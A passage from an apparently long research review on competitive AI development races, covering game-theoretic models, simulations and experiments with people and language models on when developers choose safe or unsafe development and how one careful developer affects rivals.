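The hub effect also requires players to copy whoever earns most. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 1,229 people. They placed 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an unequal network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each of 51 rounds, participants chose to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none.

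Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along almost identical curves. People were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so. The payoff differences they saw did not predict what they did next. An earlier theoretical paper, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), had predicted this result by giving simulated players the response rules that people followed in previous experiments.

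This is strong evidence against the copying rule, but weaker evidence against an effect of hubs. Participants saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, which hid the hubs' higher total income. Hubs also have little effect in the race simulations when payoffs are per link. The network had too few hubs to measure their behaviour precisely. A company with years to study a successful rival may not learn in the same way as a volunteer choosing every few seconds.

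Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also reacted to their rivals. An evolutionary model could reproduce their choices, but only with conditional strategies and more random copying than its standard version has. The network simulations have no conditional strategies and very little randomness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* predicts that conditional players will matter little in short races and more in long ones, at least among equals.

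### Rewards and pledges

Later work by some of the same researchers makes the hub strategy look harder to carry out. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) simulates an outside institution that pays cooperators on scale-free networks. The game is a prisoner's dilemma instead of the AI race, and players can still change their behaviour after the institution pays them.

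Small payments to many cooperators can leave less cooperation than no payments at all. They keep isolated cooperators alive among defectors, who profit from them and then spread into larger cooperative groups. When players always copy their most successful neighbour, paying only the hubs avoids this danger, but it takes very large sums to sway them. To eliminate nearly all defection, the institution has to make large payments and reach players at every level of the network, including those with few links. Clustering helps here too, and can cut the cost of the most efficient schemes by a factor of ten or more.

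Other studies find safer results without hubs. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that rewarding a safe rival by helping it develop faster can sometimes encourage safety without suppressing useful risk-taking. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let players agree, before a short race, to develop safely. The agreement holds only if both sides join. If one refuses, the player who offered to join develops unsafely, and the one who refused faces no penalty.

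Two players who keep their pledge earn 1 each in the units of the short-race example, ignoring the small cost of pledging. If either refuses to pledge, both go unsafe and earn 0.75 each. A player therefore can't exploit a careful rival by refusing, and pledging beats refusing at any risk above 33%. The threshold is the same in the contest between groups around hubs, but here all 100 players have equal influence.

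The main threat to a pledge is players who make it and then cheat. In one of the paper's examples, the victim can cut a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 by slowing itself from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the cheater behind. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead. Without a penalty, the pledge is much weaker, and in the model of a few frontier laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary pledge on speed does not hold.

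### From a thousand players to a handful

The simulations have between 100 and 1,024 players, whereas only a handful of developers compete at the frontier of AI. If five developers all compete with one another, each has four links and nobody is a hub. This network is a complete graph, and committed players have little effect on complete graphs in the simulations. In a short race with a 50% risk, four unsafe developers would each earn 3.75 from their four races, and a fifth that was always safe would earn almost nothing. The safe developer would make up 20% of the population, 200 times the share of the single hub in the long race, but under the copying rule the others would have no reason to follow it.

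The network model also fits the frontier poorly because it adds up separate races. A hub with 60 links can win 60 prizes, while the frontier developers are usually thought to be competing for one. *Humans Are More Diverse* has language models play a similar game, extended to more than two companies in the same race, which is closer to the situation at the frontier. The network model may suit the wider AI industry better, since many firms there compete in several markets and some in only one.

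The simulations also don't show what happens when developers want different things. Before the modeller converts any players, they differ only in their position and current strategy, and a hub moved to the edge of the network would behave like any other player there. The committed players follow a different rule, but only because the modeller imposes it on them. A regulator could do the same to a large company, but other developers would follow only if the company stayed successful under the rule and they copied its safety practices along with whatever else had made it successful.

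## Whether one careful developer slows the others

In the network simulations, a careful developer affects its rivals only if they copy it. Most economic models of the race leave out copying. Instead, each rival sees that a competitor has slowed down and chooses the pace that now suits it best, which may be slower, unchanged or faster depending on the prize, the danger and the number of developers.

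### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two developers' speeds strategic complements if a cut by one makes the other want to go slower, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to go faster. If both developers run at a speed of 60 and one commits to 40, the other would want to go below 60 in the first case and above 60 in the second.

| Rival's best reply to a speed of x | Rival's new speed | Fall in combined speed |
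|---|---|---|
| 30 + 0.5x (complements) | 50 | 30 |
| 60 (no response) | 60 | 20 |
| 90 − 0.5x (substitutes) | 70 | 10 |

In the Careful/Fast game, speeds are complements at D = 20, meaning that each developer does best by matching its rival's speed. At D = 4, a developer goes Fast whatever its rival does.

One developer's caution can make another less cautious when developers learn from the risks their rivals take. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but also that firms may delay to free-ride on their rivals' experiments. A firm that was waiting to learn from a rival's deployment may deploy first if the rival holds back.

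### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. A looser system is stronger, but if any system passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe occurs and every player loses 1. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest system. A player who chooses looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α, where α measures how much a small advantage counts. The prize is worth π, which can differ between players.

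A player that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without lowering the risk. So in every equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of care, and the player with the highest π alone determines which levels can be sustained. A developer that cares little about winning ends up as reckless as the one that cares most.

Suppose that risk rises in proportion to x, the prize is worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and α is 30, so a system 10% looser than its only rival wins 95% of the time. A single developer would take no risk, but by Polborn's formula the safest equilibrium carries a 42% risk with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five. The risk falls beyond two players because a small advantage is less likely to beat a larger field, while a catastrophe harms each player as much as before.

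A player that can bind itself to a low level of risk can slow a single rival, but not two. The following figures are new calculations from the same formulas. If one of two players commits to a level with a 10% risk, the other does best at about 11%, because a slight advantage is enough to win. If one of three players makes the same commitment, the other two still race each other, and the risk is 42%, a little higher than before.

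In Fudenberg and Koh's race between two firms, the danger again depends only on the more advanced firm. Suppose that further scaling would raise a firm's profits by 30% a year if its rival stood still. If the chance of disaster is 20% a year, the firm keeps going whatever its rival does. At 40%, it wants to stop, but only if its rival does too. A careful firm may therefore have no influence on its rival early in a race but a good deal later, when the danger has grown. Even then, its rival will not stop sooner than a monopolist would have.

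### A race through the takeoff period

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* numerically models a race between three laboratories. The race covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each laboratory choose one capability research share for the whole period. Computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has more computing power when it reaches each stage. This is one reason why halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, from 18 months to 22.

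Using a capable system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. Delay therefore adds months of exposure but makes later steps safer, and in the main scenario the gain in safety outweighs the added exposure.

The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A laboratory with a year's lead over each of two rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, so a lead matters much less than it would if the first to arrive took everything.

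A laboratory's payoff is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, times a discount for late arrival, times B + Πp. B is what a surviving laboratory is worth without the prize, Π is the prize and p is its chance of winning. With N identical laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is now the prize's share of all the value at stake. With r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, three laboratories each require a reduction of about 8.3% a month. Of this, 7.5 points come from the contest. The first term is Nr instead of r because each laboratory's own system accounts for only a third of the total danger.

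A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would require only 0.25%. If they all slow down together, no laboratory's chance of winning changes, and the rule reflects the whole danger.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
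| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

### One laboratory's restraint

Gan then holds one laboratory to a low research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one restrained | Risk if all adopt the same share | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
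|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals do slow down, but less than the restrained laboratory does. Most of the reduction in risk comes directly from that laboratory's own restraint. If it went down to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the model's hazard formula would give a risk of 61%. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only another 4 percentage points.

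Even the direct improvement depends on the assumption that each laboratory produces a third of the risk. If only the most advanced system mattered, as in the models by Polborn and by Fudenberg and Koh, one laboratory's restraint would reduce the risk only by slowing its rivals.

The payoffs show why a laboratory would hesitate to go so far alone. They are approximate, in units of B, and calculated from the model's payoff formula.

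| | Restrained laboratory | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One laboratory at 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Common rule for all | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The restrained laboratory loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's more than doubles because the rivals get both a safer world and a weaker competitor. With a milder cut, at a research share of 10%, the restrained laboratory roughly breaks even, because its better chance of surviving nearly makes up for its smaller chance of winning.

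A voluntary agreement at 0.06% would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

### How the prize changes the response

When one laboratory falls far behind, the chance of winning for each of its two rivals rises from a third to nearly a half. Each rival then gains more from an extra month of speed, because p(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning, is largest at one half. But each also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because it is more likely to win the prize.

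Which of the two effects is larger depends on the size of the prize. The table applies the model's formula for the incentive to speed up, Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp), to a race in which one of three laboratories drops out of contention.

| Prize relative to B | Incentive with three level | Incentive with two left | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.100 | +5% |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 3 (Gan's main scenario) | 0.333 | 0.300 | −10% |
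| 9 | 0.500 | 0.409 | −18% |

When one laboratory shows restraint, its rivals speed up if the prize is small. If the prize is large, they slow down because they don't want to risk losing what they now expect to win. A bigger prize therefore doesn't always make restraint more futile, as is commonly thought, even though it makes everyone race harder to begin with.

For small cuts in speed, rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times B. That multiple is 0 with two laboratories, 3 with three, 8 with four and 15 with five. A single rival therefore always slows a little, but four rivals are likely to speed up unless the prize is very large. Gan's main scenario is exactly at the threshold for three laboratories, so the other two do not respond at first when one slows slightly.

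### Safety work as an alternative to slowing down

A careful laboratory might share its safety methods with the others instead of slowing down. If these methods made all safety research 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their pace, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would end up at 66%. Sharing safety methods still helps, although faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

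Sharing capability research would slow development more, if everyone did it. When every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each one's research raises the danger for the whole industry. The laboratories then voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set. This result requires all of them to publish everything immediately, and it doesn't account for foreign rivals who could use the findings.

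### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan takes the 18 months for a racing industry and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and chooses κ to make that share an equilibrium. The model produces the 69 months from these assumptions. If the racing period is 36 months instead of 18, the common rule takes 84 months. If the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium.

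Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates for any company. The comparison between one laboratory and a common rule is more useful than the exact percentages.

The laboratories also start with the same computing power, technology, safety share and values. The restrained one differs only because Gan fixes its research share. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether restraint by a leader would achieve more than restraint by a laggard. Rivals also can't wait to see whether a laboratory keeps its promise, because each chooses a single research share for the whole period.

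### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed.

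They find a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose from AGI but races anyway. With fewer firms, each expects to gain. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan finds that a player facing just one rival behaves similarly if that rival is about to deploy.

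A small example, which is not the paper's own model, shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share x of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI in any period is proportional to its spending on speed, and if it gets there first, it causes doom with probability x. A safe winner gains 1, every firm loses 1 if there is doom, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take an average of 10 years to reach AGI on a small budget and one year on a large budget.

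| Number of firms | Risk of doom, small budgets | Risk of doom, large budgets | Value of AGI to each firm, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.14 |

The critical number here is three. With five firms on large budgets, each has a discounted payoff of −0.13 from racing. If one dropped out, it would get −0.26, because it would give up its chance of winning and still face the danger from the other four. All five would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

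In the example, bigger budgets make development safer with two firms but more dangerous with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number of firms, although more resources always bring AGI sooner. Impatience explains the reversal in the example. When AGI is worth having, firms spend on speed partly to get it earlier. With larger budgets it will arrive soon anyway, so they can put a larger share into safety. When AGI is worth less than nothing, firms have a reason to postpone it, but larger budgets weaken that reason because rivals will soon build it whatever one firm does.

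Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

The advice to have fewer firms does not hold in every model. Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 81% with four. But in Polborn's earlier model, two competitors are the worst case. The results differ because of how much of the danger each developer controls. Gan divides the danger among the laboratories, so each is responsible for a smaller part as their number grows. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk for all by the full amount, however many players there are.

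### Commitment and cautious entry

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the two-firm example with large budgets, if one firm lowers its speed share from 21% to 17% and cannot go back, the other lowers its own to 20% and the risk of doom falls to 19%. The committed firm's payoff rises by about 4% and its rival's by about a third. But if the firm committed to a speed share of 10%, it would be worse off than if it had never committed.

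Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a cautious public entrant. Private firms choose whatever balance of speed and safety gives them the highest payoff, whereas the public project is designed to put safety ahead of speed. As UChicago Harris describes it, the project is cautious because of this priority, not because it has better technology or a more pessimistic estimate of the danger. If the government let the project drop this priority once it fell behind, the project would become an ordinary competitor.

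Such a project may win the race with a safer system, and it may encourage the private firms to be more careful. But it also adds a competitor, which can make the race worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore find that cautious entry improves welfare in some environments but not in others.

In the two-firm example, adding a public project with a large budget and a fixed speed share of 10% lowers the risk of doom only from 21% to 20%. The private firms increase their speed share from 21% to 23%, so the benefit comes entirely from the chance that the public project wins. Turning one of the two private firms into such a project would lower the risk to 15%, because the other firm would cut its speed share to 18%. A government that wants to calm a race between a few firms may therefore do better to change an existing competitor than to add a new one.

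### Responding to incentives and copying success

None of these models produces the large conversions seen in the network simulations. A rival in these models calculates its own benefit, so it changes its pace only if doing so benefits it, no matter how much the careful developer earns.

Under the copying rule, nobody would imitate Gan's restrained laboratory, since it earns 0.38 while its rivals earn 1.01. The rivals still slow down, because the laboratory's restraint leaves them with more to lose. Conversely, a player that calculated its best reply would not follow a safe hub if it could earn more by staying unsafe.

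Copying can also spread safety from one developer that has adopted it to the next. In Gan's model, the two rivals stop at a research share of 35%, because going any slower would reduce each one's chance against the other too much.

Real companies probably respond to incentives and also copy successful rivals. They may calculate carefully when deciding how fast to train a model, but copy a competitor's safety practices when they cannot tell what works. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a careful developer that falls behind. Rivals will ignore it if they mainly copy success, but if they mainly respond to incentives and the prize is large, its decline allows them to slow down.

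## Whether people race because of who they are or where they stand

Models of incentives and models of copying both assume a rule for how rivals decide. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead observed how people decide in a laboratory game, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They asked whether players cut corners because of their own attitude to risk or because of the state of the race. If attitudes to risk explain it, a race model needs different types of player, but if the state of the race does, identical players may be enough, as long as the model tracks who is ahead and what each player has done.

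### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Races averaged nine rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, worth 1 step, or Unsafe, worth 1.5, and then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

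Playing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The payoffs in each round were the same as in the long-race example from Han and colleagues, ranging from 0.6 points for a safe player facing an unsafe one to 2.4 for the unsafe player. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had gone Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had gone Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

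These rules give leaders and laggards different incentives even if their attitudes to risk are the same. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who is certain to win and has about 110 points at stake loses 11 of them on average by choosing Unsafe once more, and gains 1.4. A player who is certain to lose gains the same 1.4 and risks nothing.

### What the planned tests found

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that their risk preferences would predict how often they went Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The main regressions cover 338 participants and the 2,888 choices they made after the first round. Participants with a 60% maximum went Unsafe 55.8% of the time, and those with a 90% maximum did so 56.4% of the time. With samples this large, a true difference of more than about 7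 percentage points is unlikely (calculated here from the published figures), though the margin is somewhat wider because partners influence each other.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members went Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly more than in the other groups if each participant counts as an independent observation, but not in regressions that allow for partners' influence on each other. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that the history of the race explains behaviour better than the risk level does, but the difference between groups is insignificant even in a regression that leaves the history out. The groups also played at different times and differed in composition. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, although the regressions adjust for this. People may well respond to a large change in risk, but the response is weak.

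Before the race, each person in the experiment chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, as a measure of their risk preferences. The choice did not predict unsafe play. *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham and colleagues, reanalyses the same data and finds a correlation of −0.015 between the two. Average unsafe play was between 49% and 62% for every gamble. However, Pham and colleagues found that risk preferences differed between people with different patterns of play, so these preferences may affect how people race without changing how often they go Unsafe.

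This is evidence against one simple account of who races, but much weaker evidence against the importance of aims and beliefs, because a single gamble for at most £1.40 does not measure how much someone minds losing to a rival or what they expect the rival to do.

### The rival's last move

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how play unfolded. The clearest was that people tended to go Unsafe after their rival had. A rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of going Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). That would raise an even chance to 65% for someone who had just played Safe in a level race.

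People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, with odds about 1.3 times as high as other people's. The ratio falls to about 1.2, just short of statistical significance, once the regression accounts for recent moves and position. This link between first and later choices is the best sign in the regressions of a lasting difference between people, though a modest one.

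The link between a player's move and the rival's last move does not prove that one caused the other. Someone inclined to go Unsafe will provoke unsafe replies and then go Unsafe again, which looks like a response to the rival even if that person would have done the same anyway. Unsafe moves tend to follow a rival's unsafe moves in both the main regressions and the preregistered analysis, but the size of the link depends on the statistical method. The preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, has a coefficient of only 0.282 for the rival's last move (p = 0.057). It also suggests that people who had just gone Unsafe were less likely to do it again, a tendency that barely appears in the main regressions.

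### What falling behind does

The paper's title is based on a coefficient of −0.296 for each step a player is ahead. Its p-value is 0.048, which rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out first-round choices. More importantly, the coefficient applies only when both players have just played Safe. Another coefficient, +0.466, changes the effect for a player who has just played Unsafe. Adding the published coefficients gives the effect of position in each situation.

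| Previous moves | Effect of being one step ahead | Odds of going Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After two safe moves, people who were behind were more likely to go Unsafe, as the title suggests. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates suggest that people who were ahead were more likely to go Unsafe again. The last three rows are sums calculated for this report, so their margins of error are unknown. Because people went Unsafe 58% of the time, the reversed pattern probably covers more than half of all decisions. In a simpler regression that gives position the same effect in every situation, people who were ahead went Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. "Falling behind drives unsafe development"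 is too strong a summary of these results.

Position is also hard to separate from personality in this game, because players create the gap through their own choices. Everyone starts level and each unsafe choice gains half a step, so a player who is one step ahead has gone Unsafe two more times than the rival. A leader who has just gone Unsafe may be someone who usually does, while one who has just played Safe has stopped taking risks after getting ahead, which the payoffs reward. The paper describes a fear of falling behind, but the incentives could produce the same pattern without that fear.

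Earlier contest experiments avoid this problem by assigning the starting positions. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had people play ten races each, starting level, ahead or behind, and choose how much to spend on research. They spent most when tied, less when leading and least when trailing. Research costs money in that game, which gave followers a reason to give up. Laggards in the AI race have no such reason, because going Unsafe pays a bonus. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind.

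Evidence on risk comes from professional weightlifting, where athletes must announce each lift in advance. Genakos and Pagliero's *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* found that competitors just behind the leaders took more risk. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking increased from first place to sixth, but that athletes near the bottom chose safer lifts. This resembles the theoretical models in which a laggard is dangerous only while it has a chance of winning.

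### Four rules with the same payoffs

To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary game in which players follow one of four response rules.

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which opens with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

All four have the same payoffs, but the course of a race depends heavily on which rules are paired. Two Conditionally Safe players stay Safe throughout and expect 59 points each. Two copiers that open with Unsafe stay Unsafe throughout and, with a 60% maximum risk, expect 27 points each. If one of each kind is paired, each repeats the other's last move, so they swap moves every round until the race ends.

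Two copiers stuck in mutual unsafe play behave exactly like two Always Unsafe players until one player switches to Safe. A copier then follows one round later, while an Always Unsafe player stays Unsafe. One developer's restraint could therefore work against a copier but fail against an Always Unsafe rival, and the developer could not tell from their payoffs or past conduct which it faced.

A player who plays Safe whatever the rival does fares badly in this model. Suppose an Always Safe player meets a copier that opens with Unsafe, in a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk. The copier plays Unsafe once and then Safe, so it wins by half a step with only a 10% risk of a setback. Its expected score is about 99 points, compared with 8.6 for the Always Safe player. Always Safe is not part of an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

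However, when the maximum risk is 90%, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium strategy. A Conditionally Safe player facing one that is always Unsafe stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it loses but never faces the setback. It averages 16.6 points, while two players who are always Unsafe average only 6.8 each.

The model predicts people's behaviour poorly when its players reliably copy success. By Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, it then predicts unsafe play of 99% at a 10% maximum, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, while the participants' figures were 64%, 56% and 56%. To fit those figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying so unreliable that a player would adopt a strategy worth 50 points more only 62% of the time. But players who chose among the four rules at random would go Unsafe half the time, so a noisy model will come fairly close to the human figures whether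 or not people follow these rules.

Pham and colleagues offer more direct evidence by sorting participants by how they played. About half opened aggressively and tended to respond to their rival's moves, while 39% started cautiously. Only 5.6% were in a group marked by trying to catch up. The groups overlap a good deal, and another method might divide people differently. But participants varied widely even though the game gave them all the same payoffs.

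### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported results from seven large language model endpoints (particular models as their developers serve them to customers), each playing the game against itself. The table compares them with people over the first five rounds. The last column shows the best predictor of the next choice, with its share of the total weight in a statistical model of that player's behaviour.

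| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, as explained below |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between the players (33%) |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
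| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

On average, GPT-5.4-nano behaves almost like people do. But the rival's last move has only 7% of the weight in predicting the model's choices, compared with 48% for people, and predictions of the model's choices are barely better than chance. About half of its races fit none of the common patterns that a clustering algorithm found across all players. Someone who used it as a stand-in for people because of its average would get the wrong answer about reactions to a careful rival.

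The average is even less informative for Claude Opus 5. It went Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, so its 33% average describes hardly any race it played. The statistical model gives the rival's last move a weight of 43%, but Pham and colleagues explain that this is misleading because both copies were reacting to the same risk level. Each copy's move therefore predicted the other's even if neither was responding to its rival.

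The clustering algorithm found eleven patterns of play. People showed all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Some of that contrast is expected, because 340 different people will vary more than one model that plays repeatedly. The differences between the seven AI models are more relevant to models of competitive races, because the seven faced identical payoffs and still behaved like seven different types.

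These may not be differences in strategy, because a model can return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail, but they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. If any of the seven have similar weaknesses, some of the variation between them may come from different mistakes.

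The way the game was presented also affected players' choices. When Pham and colleagues gave players a card listing the immediate consequences of each move, unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. In another test, they replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q and told the story of the race in several ways. The story changed the model's behaviour when P stood for Safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical.

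Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured risk preferences made almost no difference, but the comparison is uneven because a description in a prompt works more like an order than a disposition.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano without a description went Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking description, it went Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players who often go Unsafe end up in front. In the human experiment, too, it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. Without a description, it went Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time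 in every position.

### What the game leaves out

In this game, only a winner or tied player risks a setback, and it affects only that player's earnings, so trailing protects a player. That protection would disappear if the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings. With a maximum risk of 90%, a Conditionally Safe player facing an always-Unsafe one would then expect about 1.7 points instead of 16.6. Matching the rival from the start would yield an expected 6.8 points if a single draw determined whether both players lost their earnings, so the safer rule would lose the advantage that makes it the equilibrium. The high-risk results are therefore weak evidence about a race in which one developer's failure harms everyone.

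Contest research gives another reason to expect a difference. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that risk-taking in a two-person contest depends on the size of the lead and on whether the rivals' risky bets tend to succeed or fail together. Their participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

The players were also individuals with two minutes to make each decision and £2 to win. A company has investors, a board and staff who may disagree, and its strategy may outlast the people who chose it. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have played unsafely without competition.

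Above all, the experiment did not assign differences in aims or capability. Both players started level, moved at the same speeds and competed for the same prize. The results show that people with identical payoffs can respond differently, but not what happens when one player fears disaster more, hates losing more or starts ahead.

### An experiment with assigned differences

A follow-up could keep the same basic game and assign starting positions at random. Some pairs would start level, while in others one player would start two steps ahead, so the follower would need four more unsafe choices than the leader to catch up. Each participant would play several races against new rivals, as leader, follower and equal. Comparing each person's behaviour across positions would measure the effect of where people stand, and comparing different people in the same position would measure the effect of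 who they are.

An experiment could use payments to give players different aims. For example, when the rival wins without a setback, tolerant players could receive 80 points and hostile players 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model, extended to unequal enmity, predicts that the leader's safety will depend on the follower's payment but not on the leader's own. A leader who played more safely when its own payment was higher would contradict that prediction and suggest that good intentions matter even under pressure.

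Half the pairs would face private risk, and the rest would face a shared disaster whose probability depended on how often the more reckless player had chosen Unsafe. Shared risk would also allow a test of Polborn's prediction that players choose the same level of recklessness even if they value winning differently. In pairs that start level, one player would compete for 200 points and the other for 100, and both would know this. If the player with less to win were consistently safer, a model that considered only the most reckless player would be incomplete.

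Before showing players the rival's latest move, the experimenter could ask them to choose one move to use if it was Safe and another if it was Unsafe, and the game would then carry out the choice that applied. This would reveal players' response rules directly, distinguishing someone who always goes Unsafe from someone who is only copying an unsafe rival, even in a race where the rival never plays Safe. Another group could play alone for the same prize to show how much of the risk-taking comes from competition.

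Judging by how much people varied in the original experiment, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take roughly 90 independent participants per condition. Two levels of payment for each player and two kinds of risk make eight conditions, so the experiment would need at least 720 people, and more because partners influence each other. Replacing some individuals with teams of three who must agree on each move would make the game a little more like decision-making in a company, but each team would need three participants instead of one.

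## What studies of shared resources found about unequal participants

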